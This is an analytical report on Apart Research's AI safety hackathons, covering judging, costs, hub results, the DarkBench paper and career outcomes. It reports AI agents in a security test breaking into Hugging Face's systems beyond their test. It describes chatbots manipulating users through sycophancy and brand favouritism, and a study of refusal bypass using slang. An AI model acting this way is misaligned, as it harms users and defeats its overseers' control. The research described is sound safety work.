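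Groups other than Apart also run sprints. The AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, run with the company AE Studio, lasts from December 7 to 12, 2026, and teams of one to three people submit a two-page write-up and a three-minute video. A student group at the University of Virginia held a hackathon in October 2026 with a kickoff and a single build day a week later, according to the Virginia AI Security Initiative's *Events* page. Many of Apart's sprints have a co-organiser, such as the French AI safety centre CeSIA or BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

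### Choosing a theme

Apart and its partners can build a sprint around a recent event. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held in November, took its theme from an incident in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test had turned a shared directory into a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants chose among four tracks: keeping agents contained, studying how groups of agents organise, securing the systems agents use to identify themselves and communicate, and monitoring groups of agents.

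Partners also benefit from taking part. JaimeRV (almost certainly Apart's chief executive, Jaime Raldúa Veuthey) reports in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (2025) that METR, which tests AI models, got hundreds of test tasks from sprint participants and a chance to spot people to hire. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had participants try out its tools.

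At a biosecurity sprint in April 2026, each of the four tracks had a sponsor that also supplied mentors and judges (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). Newcomers therefore work with an organisation that wants the answer, which Nanda's list could not offer. The sponsor can also influence what newcomers come to see as important.

Some themes need extra care. The organisers of the biosecurity sprint ruled out tracks that directly tested biosafety measures for weaknesses, and they planned to review every report for dangerous information before publication.

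### From sign-up to report

Signing up takes a minute or two. For Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), which runs from December 11 to 13, the form requires only a name, an email address and a location. People can also describe their experience, from none to published work, and suggest a project. Apart makes its selections after the event, so mentors don't have to choose among thousands of proposals beforehand, as they do in Google Summer of Code.

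On the first day, participants hear short online talks. At a sprint in June 2026, Apart Research's *HackTalk* covered how models refuse requests in languages with little training data. It was scheduled for 15 to 30 minutes, plus 10 to 15 for questions. Participants usually also get computing credits. In December, each person will receive $500 to spend on a sponsor's platform.

People who come without a team have to find one quickly. At the first jam, they looked for teammates in a virtual room where participants moved around as small figures. Kran then moved the search to the chat service Discord, which worked better for questions and discussion.

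By Sunday night, each team uploads a report as a PDF, with a title and a short summary. Teams can also add code, slides and a recorded presentation. The December deadline is 11:59 p.m. "Anywhere on Earth", so teams have until the day ends in the last time zone.

### Half an hour per report

Judges at the September 2026 sprint gave each report three scores from 1 to 5, for its potential impact, the soundness of the work and the clarity of the writing. A 3 meant "solid hackathon work", and Apart expected at most 5–10% of projects to earn a 5 on any one scale. Judges also wrote a critique of each report, which Apart passed on without the judges' names. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes a judge's workload as eight reports at 20 to 30 minutes each, including the written feedback.

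At that pace, reading all 234 reports once takes between 78 and 117 hours. If every judge read eight, Apart would need about 30 judges. Apart aims to send feedback to every team, but a team gets none if its judge never files a review. The feedback may be worth more to a newcomer than the score, because nobody else is obliged to check a weekend project.

The prizes are modest. November's global prizes totaled $4,000, including $2,000 for first place, and December's total at least $8,000. Apart will also match a December winner's prize for whoever referred them. A sprint pays only for the best work, which gives people less reason to submit careless entries than Hacktoberfest's T-shirts did. Cash could still attract some, but those would go to judges who agreed to read them.

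### A wide entry and a narrow exit

For someone who wants a research career, the better prize is an invitation to continue the project. Apart started with a Fellowship, in which a team spends four to six months turning its project into a research paper. In late 2024 it added the Studio, a shorter stage between the sprint and the Fellowship.

An invited team first had about two weeks to turn its report into a clear blog post. Apart Research's *Blogpost*, the instructions for this step, suggested adding more samples, an analysis of uncertainty and a comparison with earlier work. It warned against trying to improve the method, because teams would probably take on too much. Apart gave feedback on the posts and used them to decide who entered the Studio. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, participants there spent about four weeks writing a research proposal, with weekly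 progress forms and help on request. Teams with the most suitable proposals could then join the Fellowship. Apart sometimes invited reliable people whose proposals it had rejected to join another team.

Apart may have since dropped the Studio or merged it into the Fellowship. Its website now lists Sprints, Fellowships and Grand Challenges (research programs on hard open problems), but no Studio. Apart also promises selected teams from the November and December sprints a direct route to the Fellowship.

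Apart deliberately admits almost everyone to its sprints but takes very few people through to the final stage. JaimeRV argues that a weekend sprint lets an experienced physicist or engineer try AI safety research without moving or leaving a job, and lets Apart judge people by their work instead of their credentials. Those who go no further still have some research experience and a report to show. Apart can then concentrate its mentoring on the people and projects that seem most promising.

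Apart estimates that a sprint with at least 300 people costs about $12,500, which is at most about $42 a person. Its estimates for the later stages are about $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow. Offering a Fellowship to all 300 sprint participants would therefore cost about $1.5 million.

Using a short test to decide who gets longer mentoring makes sense only if the test picks the right people. A weekend favours those who work fast, write well in English and have no children to look after. Patience often matters in research, but someone who needs three days to understand a problem will have little to submit on Sunday. JaimeRV's post, which is also an appeal for donations, supports the model with examples of people who went on to good jobs. These examples can't show how many capable researchers Apart turned away.

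People can now also apply directly to a fellowship run with outside mentors, which Apart Research announced in *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*. The fellowship requires at least eight hours a week and is unpaid by default, though applicants can ask for a stipend.

### Seventeen hubs in one weekend

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held from June 19 to 21, 2026, is the best-documented sprint. Apart ran it online and at 17 hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia, where participants could work together in person. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance, and they submitted 216 reports.

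Local groups decided how to run their hubs. Organizers in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's talks and mentoring to teams working together in one room, according to Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026). Secure AI Futures Lab invited people to a university campus in New Delhi for one of the three days, according to its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026).

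Organisers in Colombia and Mexico later published detailed accounts. Gelves (2026) describes the Colombian hub in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, and Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) describe the hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*.

| | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | About 3 months |
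| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Came | 33 | 65 |
| Projects submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Projects in the global top 20% | 6 | 1 |
| Cost per person who came | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per project | $310 | About $120 |

### Bogotá chose its participants

Besides Apart's usual questions, Gelves asked each applicant to the Bogotá hub which specific problem they wanted to work on and how they would start. The hub had about 40 places but accepted about 60 people, because Gelves expected many not to come. Of those accepted, 33 (55%) came, close to the 61% of registered people who came in Mexico and the 52% who took part in the first jam. Organizers of free events apparently have to expect four or five people in ten to stay away.

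People also left during the weekend. On Sunday, a national election day, 24 participants were still working. About 15 presented their work that evening, and 12 stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. Of the 33 participants, 25 submitted a report, usually as part of a small team.

Two of the hub's 11 projects were among the six winners, earning $1,000 each, and two more were among the seven honourable mentions. One winning team built an open dataset of attacks in Colombia that used modified commercial drones. The other winner, working alone, studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead to socially biased answers. Apart reserved three of the winning places for Latin America, so the ranking against all 216 projects is a fairer measure. The hub did even better in that ranking, with three projects in the top 5%.

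Selection probably explains much of this. Gelves accepted about a third of the applicants and favoured people who had already engaged with AI safety. Most of those accepted had still never done research in the field, and only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published any. Gelves believes answers to the extra question predict the quality of a report better than credentials do. That may be true, but the hub has no reports from rejected applicants to compare.

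Working in a hub doesn't seem to guarantee a good report. Based on the locations teams reported, 129 of the 216 projects came from the 17 hub cities, and 30 of these (23%) reached the top 20%. Without Bogotá, the share is 24 of 118, or 20%, which is what an average group of projects would achieve. Da Nang, in Vietnam, had only one project, although *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the hub's event page, reports 16 attendees. That project reached the top 5%.

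Hubs may be better at helping people enjoy the weekend and meet each other. All 16 people who answered a survey after the Bogotá event were satisfied, and their complaints were practical. The internet connection was unreliable and the hub had no computing credits, so people used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing. Gelves hadn't published a list of participants in advance, which made it hard to form teams on Friday, and one strong participant left partly because of this. The best technical mentors were available only online.

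### Turning a product into a question

At the Mexican hubs, by contrast, most participants were students or people early in their careers. Only a few had encountered AI safety before, and none had done research in it. The organisers prepared them with talks in the months before the event and a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day.

During the practice session on the first day, the organisers found that many participants wrongly expected to spend the weekend building a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version of a product that a company could offer to customers. Montalvo and colleagues call this an "industry MVP mindset". Because the organisers noticed it early, mentors had time to steer the teams towards research.

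Suppose a team worries that people can get dangerous advice from a chatbot by asking in Mexican slang. If the team wanted to build a product, it would make a filter and stop once it blocked the five requests in its demonstration, without knowing whether it would block others. If the team wanted to do research, it would test whether the chatbot refuses less often when the request is in slang. It would write perhaps 100 requests, each in both standard Spanish and slang, count the refusals and report the difference. Finding no difference would also be useful. *Slang Bypass*, one of the Mexican projects, measured this kind of failure.

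The participants' mistake is understandable, because most hackathons do reward products and Apart's own wording can suggest that its sprints do too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe each submission to the biosecurity sprint as a "research MVP", and the December sprint asks for prototypes. A tool can be a good result, but newcomers need to hear on Friday that it counts as research only if the report includes evidence of how well it works.

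Of the 19 Mexican projects, one ranked in the global top 20% and four in the top half. This is clearly worse than average, since a typical group of 19 would have about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half. The organisers consider the result notable for such inexperienced participants, but it doesn't fit well with their conclusion that experience mattered less than they had expected. Apart did choose one Mexican project, on how a medium-sized country could protect its sovereignty over AI, for its Fellowship, so the programme, though selective, was open to beginners too.

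### What $35 a head leaves out

The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, of which Apart paid $3,030. Nearly half went on food. The rented house, where participants from other cities could also sleep, cost $528. AI tools for building the website and finding people to invite cost $329. LinkedIn advertisements cost about $180 and brought in one application.

In Mexico, universities and a state innovation centre provided the venues for free. This explains only part of the difference in cost, because the Bogotá house cost only $16 a person. Food in Bogotá cost $48 a person, more than the Mexican hubs spent per person in total.

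Neither figure includes prizes, judging or the online platform, which Apart provided centrally. If a sprint for 300 people costs Apart its usual $12,500, that adds roughly $40 per person, though some of this may overlap with its payments to hubs. Local organizers running a sprint without Apart would have to find their own judges and prize money as well as a room.

The largest omission is people's time. The Mexican event had 65 participants and 42 other roles, filled by six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six volunteers, although some people had more than one role. The organisers also worked as volunteers. If each worked just four hours a week for 12 weeks, together they would have spent 288 hours before the weekend began, or more than four hours per participant.

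### Why organiser time runs out first

Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job, did most of the work in Bogotá alone, with regular advice and some help on site. The workload left Gelves short of sleep that week, and on the first evening Gelves handed the opening remarks to a volunteer without checking the material. The session went poorly, and Gelves suspects that this and a dull recorded introduction lowered attendance for the rest of the weekend.

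The work also continues after the weekend. Over the following month, the Bogotá group held a picnic and one-to-one conversations, posted opportunities daily in a chat group and encouraged people to take courses. One of the speakers was discussing a local research group. Nine of the 16 survey respondents said they were continuing their project or starting related work. That is a hopeful sign at best, since having plans to continue made no detectable difference in Nolte and colleagues' study of Devpost projects. The Mexican organisers report that several research centres and the Jalisco state government have since taken an interest in their work, but they describe no comparable program for participants.

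Gelves argues that organiser time limited the hub, rather than talent or money. About 120 applicants didn't get a place, and each participant cost only $104, but organisers had to do all the outreach, mentoring and follow-up on evenings and weekends. The argument is convincing about talent but less so about money, since time is scarce here mainly because nobody pays for it, and Gelves is asking for funding to do the job full-time.

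Paying an organiser $24,000 a year to run six sprints for 33 people each would add about $121 per participant, more than doubling the cost. The cost per participant would still be less than a quarter of what Apart spends on one Studio participant. The organiser would have about two months per sprint, enough time to keep in touch with the people who came.

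## What have AI safety sprints produced in research and careers?

Apart Research's sprints have led to one highly rated paper and a number of smaller ones, and some participants now work in AI safety. But the highly rated paper took far more work after the sprint weekend than during it, and Apart's founder was one of its authors from the start. Apart's published career figures also have no comparison group, so they don't show how many of these people would have found similar work without a sprint.

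### Out of 1,000 participants

Apart Research published its totals in a fundraising appeal in November 2025, and Apart's *About* page had newer ones by October 2026.

| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 45 | Over 50 |
| Participants | Over 5,000 | Over 8,700 |
| Reports or projects submitted | 485 | Over 1,700 |
| Fellows | 105 | Over 100 |
| Publications | 22, all peer-reviewed | Over 60 |
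| Placements | 30 | No figure |
| Reports per 100 participants | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| Publications per 100 reports | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The 30 people placed took up positions at more than 20 organisations. The earlier totals work out to 97 reports, 21 fellows, six placements and four or five peer-reviewed papers per 1,000 participants.

Most people who sign up for a sprint never submit an entry. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) reports 153 sign-ups and 23 entries from about 60 people. At the same rate of 2.6 people per entry, the 97 reports would have come from about 250 people, roughly one in 12 of whom became a fellow. Most of those who drop out seem never to turn up, since 25 of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá hub submitted a report.

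These rates compare running totals and don't follow individuals. A fellowship takes four to six months and a paper then has to get through review, so recent participants, including more than 1,000 from one sprint in November 2025, had not had time to reach the later stages. Anyone who attended five sprints may count as five participants. There is one paper for every five fellows, but papers usually have several authors, so the share of fellows who have published is probably well above a fifth.

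The meaning of "participant" has also changed. When Apart Research described a hackathon on testing AI systems in December 2022, it counted only the 34 people who had submitted its 11 projects. Later totals seem to include everyone who signed up.

The two sets of totals almost certainly don't count the same things. From the first set to the second, Apart's totals rose by at least 1,215 projects but at most about 3,800 participants, or at least about 32 projects per 100 new participants. No single sprint with published numbers comes close. The democracy sprint had 15 entries per 100 sign-ups, and a 2024 sprint on ideas for start-ups had 11, according to Apart Research. The January 2026 sprint on AI manipulation had at most 14 per 100 participants, and the September 2026 sprint on responding to AI incidents had 24. Even at September's rate, the new participants would have submitted only about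 900 projects. The October total therefore probably includes older projects that were not counted in the earlier total of 485.

The apparent tripling of publications is just as doubtful. The 22 were peer-reviewed papers by fellows, while the 60 "publications in AI safety" could include papers that haven't passed peer review and work by Apart's own research staff. The "over 100" fellows in 2026 could mean 105, as before, or many more. The November 2025 figures are older but better to use.

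### How a weekend report became DarkBench

DarkBench, Apart's best-known paper, began at a sprint. It presents a set of prompts that test whether chatbots manipulate users, for example by favouring the developer's products or pretending to be a friend. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the work to Apart's sprints in its acknowledgements, and VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* also describes it as a hackathon project that later became formal research. Two earlier versions show how much the researchers changed the work.

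| | Weekend report | Second version | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 500 conversations that users had shared | 392 purpose-written questions | 660 purpose-written prompts |
| Systems tested | ChatGPT and two OpenAI models | Two models | 14 models |
| Who graded the answers | One AI model | The two models under test | Three AI models, checked against three people |

The weekend report came out of a 2024 hackathon on the security of systems with several AI agents. In *Seemingly Human*, Park, Lu and Kran (2024) had an AI model search the conversations for nine kinds of behaviour, such as befriending the user or keeping answers short to save computing costs. They then replayed the users' messages to two OpenAI models to see whether newer models behaved worse. They checked some of the results by hand and found a few errors, but didn't measure how often the AI grader was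 wrong. The report also shows signs of haste, as its text cites none of the five works in its reference list, which probably came with the template.

In *Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs*, Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar then wrote questions to provoke this behaviour. They gave the questions to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and had each model grade its own answers and the other's.

For the published paper, Kran and colleagues narrowed nine kinds of behaviour to six and collected 9,240 answers from 14 models. Three AI models graded every answer, and three people graded 1,680 examples for comparison. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For harmful content, the AI graders' agreement with the human graders was between 0.90 and 0.98. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, one AI grader's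 agreement was only 0.27. The Gemini grader was also more lenient than the others when Gemini models promoted their own brand. A team using a single AI grader would have struggled to find either problem in a weekend.

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper after the extra work and gave it one of its few speaking slots. The paper found manipulative behaviour in 48% of the conversations on average, but the prompts were designed to elicit it, so ordinary users would see it less often.

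DarkBench is good evidence that a sprint can start a serious paper, but weak evidence of what a team of newcomers can expect. Esben Kran, Apart's founder, designed the analysis for the weekend report and wrote it up. He and Lu could not judge the project or share in any prize. Three of the published paper's six authors gave Apart as their affiliation, and the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the work.

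### Other routes from a weekend to a paper or poster

Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) began their project at Apart's AI Forecasting Hackathon, received comments from the judges on their first draft, and continued with funding and support from Apart. They write that the work would not have been possible without that later help. Although people tend to be generous in acknowledgements, they directly credit the help they received in the months after the sprint more than the sprint itself.

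The fastest way for sprint participants to present their work to researchers is through a poster. Apart planned its January 2026 sprint with the organisers of a workshop on AI manipulation, held less than seven weeks after the sprint. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that the best of the 70 projects were invited to present posters there. Presenting a poster lets newcomers meet people who know the subject, which may be worth more to them than a line on a CV. But because Apart had arranged this route in advance, an invitation is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by a conference unconnected to the sprint.

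Teams with a few more weeks can attempt somewhat more ambitious work. Apart Research says that many research proposals from its Studio, the stage after the sprint, became workshop papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Participants in EleutherAI's summer program also often worked for several more months to get a workshop paper. In a weekend, teams can apparently find a question and see whether it is worth pursuing, but they can seldom answer it.

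### What METR got from a weekend

In some sprints, participants submit something other than a report. METR needed many tasks, such as finding security holes in a network, for testing what AI models can do on their own. In March 2024 it held the Code Red Hackathon with Apart Research, whose *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* invited people to earn money by creating such tasks.

METR had already offered to pay for task ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations. In *Bounty*, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and in some cases more than 20. The tasks had to be free of bugs and loopholes, so that a model's success or failure would reflect its ability. In its later guide, METR offered $300 for each hour a professional would need.

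Newcomers can describe a task in an afternoon, but making one that runs reliably is much harder. According to an unconfirmed tally, the hackathon produced 230 ideas, 108 specifications and 28 implementations. If that is right, METR got about one working task for every eight ideas, and the "hundreds of Tasks" in Apart Research's appeal must be mostly descriptions.

None of these figures shows how many tasks METR used, which matters most. METR did use some work by outsiders. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who wrote a task in April 2024 that became part of METR's collection. That was the month after the hackathon, and the task may have no connection with it. METR has since stopped accepting bounty submissions indefinitely, perhaps because it had enough tasks or because checking strangers' work took too long.

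Still, METR's hackathon had an advantage over most sprints because METR needed the results and could test whether each one worked. Even if only 28 tasks ran, METR had 28 more than before, and a good specification could have saved its engineers time.

### One judge, eight reports

In ordinary sprints, the judges decide who gets noticed, so their scores need to be reliable. Schipper judged eight of the 234 entries at the September 2026 sprint and found half an hour per report about right. Schipper read seven of them in one evening and worried more about becoming stricter or more lenient along the way than about the time per report.

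As a precaution, Schipper had therefore copied out Apart's scoring guide word for word and asked the same questions of every report, such as whether an outsider could check its main claim. Schipper had also written a sentence explaining each score, to compare with the next report that got the same one. The guide requires a report to acknowledge its limitations to earn 3 out of 5 for soundness, so Schipper normally gave at most a 2 to any report that didn't, however good the rest of it was.

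A short script then compared the first four reports with the last four. The average score rose from 2.50 to 3.25 for clarity, from 2.50 to 3.00 for impact and from 2.25 to 2.50 for soundness. Schipper concluded that the grading standard had slipped, particularly for clarity.

The numbers alone don't support that conclusion. The eight clarity scores can be divided into a first four and a last four in 70 ways, and in 36 of them the averages differ by at least 0.75. So a gap this large would appear about half the time even if the judge's standard never changed. The last four reports may simply have been clearer. The better evidence is that Schipper reread the first four and decided that two of their scores had been too harsh. Schipper was looking for harshness by then, but two changes in four reports is still a lot.

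### Do different judges agree?

A single judge's consistency matters less if several judges read each report. For its biosecurity sprint in April 2026, Apart expected more than 100 teams and had more than 40 judges. If each judge read eight reports, every team would get about three reviews, enough to calculate how well the judges agreed, as Kran and colleagues did for the graders in DarkBench. Publishing that figure would reveal more about Apart's selection than success stories do.

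At the 2024 sprint on start-ups, Apart Research tried to correct for harsh and lenient judges by choosing the winners with a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical method that can estimate how generous each judge is and adjust the scores. If one judge's scores average 2.4 and another's average 3.4, a 3 from the first is probably better than a 3 from the second.

The second judge may just have had better reports. Schipper's soundness scores varied enough that chance alone would move the average of eight reports by about a third of a point. The model can tell a harsh judge from a weak set of reports only if judges score some of the same reports. It also assumes that a judge is equally harsh all evening, so it wouldn't correct for the drift that worried Schipper.

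Half an hour is also very little time to read and comment on a research report. One winning team at the democracy sprint had asked 38 people to tell real public comments from AI-written ones. Kran, one of the judges, suggested that the team show how much the answers varied, then found that the appendix already included this and added a note saying so. The team lost nothing in this case, but a judge who missed the only test of a report's main claim might score it much lower.

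### Reports that an AI could write

AI tools make the judges' job harder, as they did for Google Summer of Code mentors, because they can turn work with little substance into a well-organised report. Schipper warns that a polished document can make its method seem sounder than it is.

None of Apart's three scores depends on who wrote the text. Some open-source projects are stricter with newcomers about AI use. TARDIS's *AI and LLM Usage Policy* requires them to disclose any AI use and to understand all the code they submit. Those who hide their AI use or can't explain their code face instant disqualification.

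A similar rule would suit sprints, but judges would have to ask their questions live, as in Google Summer of Code. At the two 2024 sprints, the winners gave short talks after the judging. Apart could hold these talks before awarding the prizes and ask each finalist why they chose their method and what result would have changed their mind. Ten teams at ten minutes each would take under two hours. The other 224 teams wouldn't be questioned, but misjudging them would matter less because they aren't competing for a place in the Fellowship.

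### Thirty placements and no comparison group

Apart Research's evidence for its effect on careers is mainly individual stories. According to Apart, Philip Quirke had no experience of AI before the Fellowship and went on to write five papers and lead research at the company Martian. Sami Jawhar, a co-author of DarkBench, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. Cameron Tice and Zainab Ali Majid each founded an AI safety organisation.

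These people probably stood out before Apart met them. Apart looks for experienced scientists and engineers, then selects them by the quality of their research. Someone who can produce an impressive report in a weekend would impress other employers too. Apart also picked the stories from a larger list, so they show the best outcomes rather than typical ones. Its count may be too low, because organisers in Paris and elsewhere reported career changes that Apart had not tracked.

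Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates in one testimonial that the Fellowship saved him 1.5 to 2 years. This is only one person's guess, but the program may get people into the field sooner without changing how many get there, which a count of placements wouldn't show. If it saved all 30 people as much time, Apart would have added 45 to 60 years of research, a large benefit even if they would all eventually have found such jobs.

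The benefit to the field also depends on who would otherwise have been hired. If METR had a second candidate nearly as good as Jawhar, the field gained only the difference between them, though the job may have meant a great deal to Jawhar. Tice and Majid created new organisations, so their cases may be worth more to the field if those organisations do useful work.

The cost of each additional placement depends on how many placements would have happened without Apart, which is unknown. At Apart's recent average costs, 45 sprints, 45 Studio participants and 105 fellows would have cost roughly $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. This estimate is probably too high for the early sprints, which were much smaller, and it leaves out volunteers' time and donated computing. If only one placement in three happened because of Apart, each of those cost about $113,000. Donors might reasonably pay either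 amount for a good researcher, but they should know which is closer to the actual cost.

### Following the teams on both sides of the line

Apart could test whether its Fellowship leads people into AI safety research by comparing those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Before a sprint, it would set a rule for invitations, such as inviting every team in the top 10%. Two years later, researchers who didn't know which teams had been invited would check whether each person was doing AI safety research anywhere.

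Teams with higher scores would tend to do better even without the Fellowship, so the researchers would look for a sudden jump at the line in the share of people doing safety research, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose that share rises gradually from 8% among teams far below the line to 12% among those just below it, then jumps to 25% just above it. Ability rises gradually with the score, so it can't easily explain the jump. The method fails if organisers make exceptions for teams they like, because the people just above the line would then differ from those just below in ways the scores don't measure.

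Unreliable judging is unfair to the teams, but it would help here, because luck would largely decide whether a borderline team landed above or below the cutoff.

Drawing lots among the borderline teams, as suggested for Outreachy's finalists, would be better still. A simple lottery would need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, or 293 in each for a rise from 20% to 30%. The same comparison without a lottery would need several times as many. Apart supported 105 fellows in about three years, so even with a lottery it would need two to four years to detect a large effect. A cheaper stage like the Studio could fill the groups sooner.

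This would measure the value of the Fellowship but not of the weekend, because an online sprint turns nobody away and so has no rejected applicants to follow. Many people sign up for a sprint and never submit anything, so Apart could instead offer to find teammates for a randomly chosen half of those who sign up. Suppose the offer raised the share who submit from 40% to 60%, and finishing a sprint made people 30 percentage points more likely to start another safety project within six months. The share starting another project would then be 6 points higher in the half with the offer. Two sprints as large as September's could probably provide enough data to detect that difference, if about 20% of the half without the offer started another project. An effect on jobs would be much smaller, and almost certainly too small to detect with two sprints.

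### Is it a cheap way to find talent?

Apart Research's main argument for sprints is that they let people try the work, and let organisers judge them, with little commitment on either side. Somebody who hates the work has lost two days, far less than they would lose by starting a year-long degree or moving abroad. This argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on how many careers Apart changes, since finding out that research is a bad fit is useful too.

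Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also argue that sprints help the research itself, because they bring in people from outside the usual conferences, whose independent attempts can show which problems are tractable and what the field has overlooked. If 20 teams try to detect AI-designed DNA sequences and all get stuck at the same point, that is worth knowing even if none of their reports is good. But someone has to compare the reports to notice it. The organisers of the biosecurity sprint planned a talk to do this, which seems a better use of expert time than ranking the entries more precisely.

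The most obvious objection is that the work is shallow. Schipper, who isn't hostile to sprints, thought that two of the eight reports "stood up properly" and called this a normal result for a weekend. Eight reports are too few to generalise from, since the true share of sound reports could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Winning entries can also be incomplete. One winner at the democracy sprint was a tool that identifies misinformation and writes replies to it, and Kran commented that the obvious next step was to check its accuracy. Apart responds that it uses the weekend as a filter and develops only the best projects. That is a fair defence as long as nobody cites the other reports as finished research. It would also help if each published report included a note on whether anyone had checked the result.

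Minh, a reviewer at the start-up sprint, had launched a website for AI safety prizes. According to Apart Research, Minh told a team with a similar idea that small one-off prizes don't scale well and that funding larger projects attracts more effort. Minh was discussing a prize platform, but the point also applies to sprints, because a few thousand dollars in prizes can bring people in for a weekend but can't pay anyone to spend the following months turning a report like *Seemingly Human* into a paper like *DarkBench*.

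Sprints also take up reviewers' time. If a quarter of reports are sound and each takes 25 minutes to read, judges spend an hour and 40 minutes for every sound report, or five hours if three judges read each one. Reviewing the other reports is still useful, because those teams may learn more from the criticism than the winners do. But the time per sound report would rise quickly if AI tools let people submit plausible reports with little work, as happened with pull requests.

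The last worry is that there are too few places for the people found through sprints. According to its own appeal, Apart had about four full-time staff in November 2025, was at capacity and could not support all the qualified applicants it already had. Another sprint would mostly add to the number of good people it turns away. Apart replies that those people keep their experience and their report, and that some contribute their expertise without changing careers. These are real benefits, but neither requires Apart to hold sprints more often. The $12,500 that pays for one more sprint would support two or three more fellows, which is probably a better use of the money while Apart is turning away qualified people.
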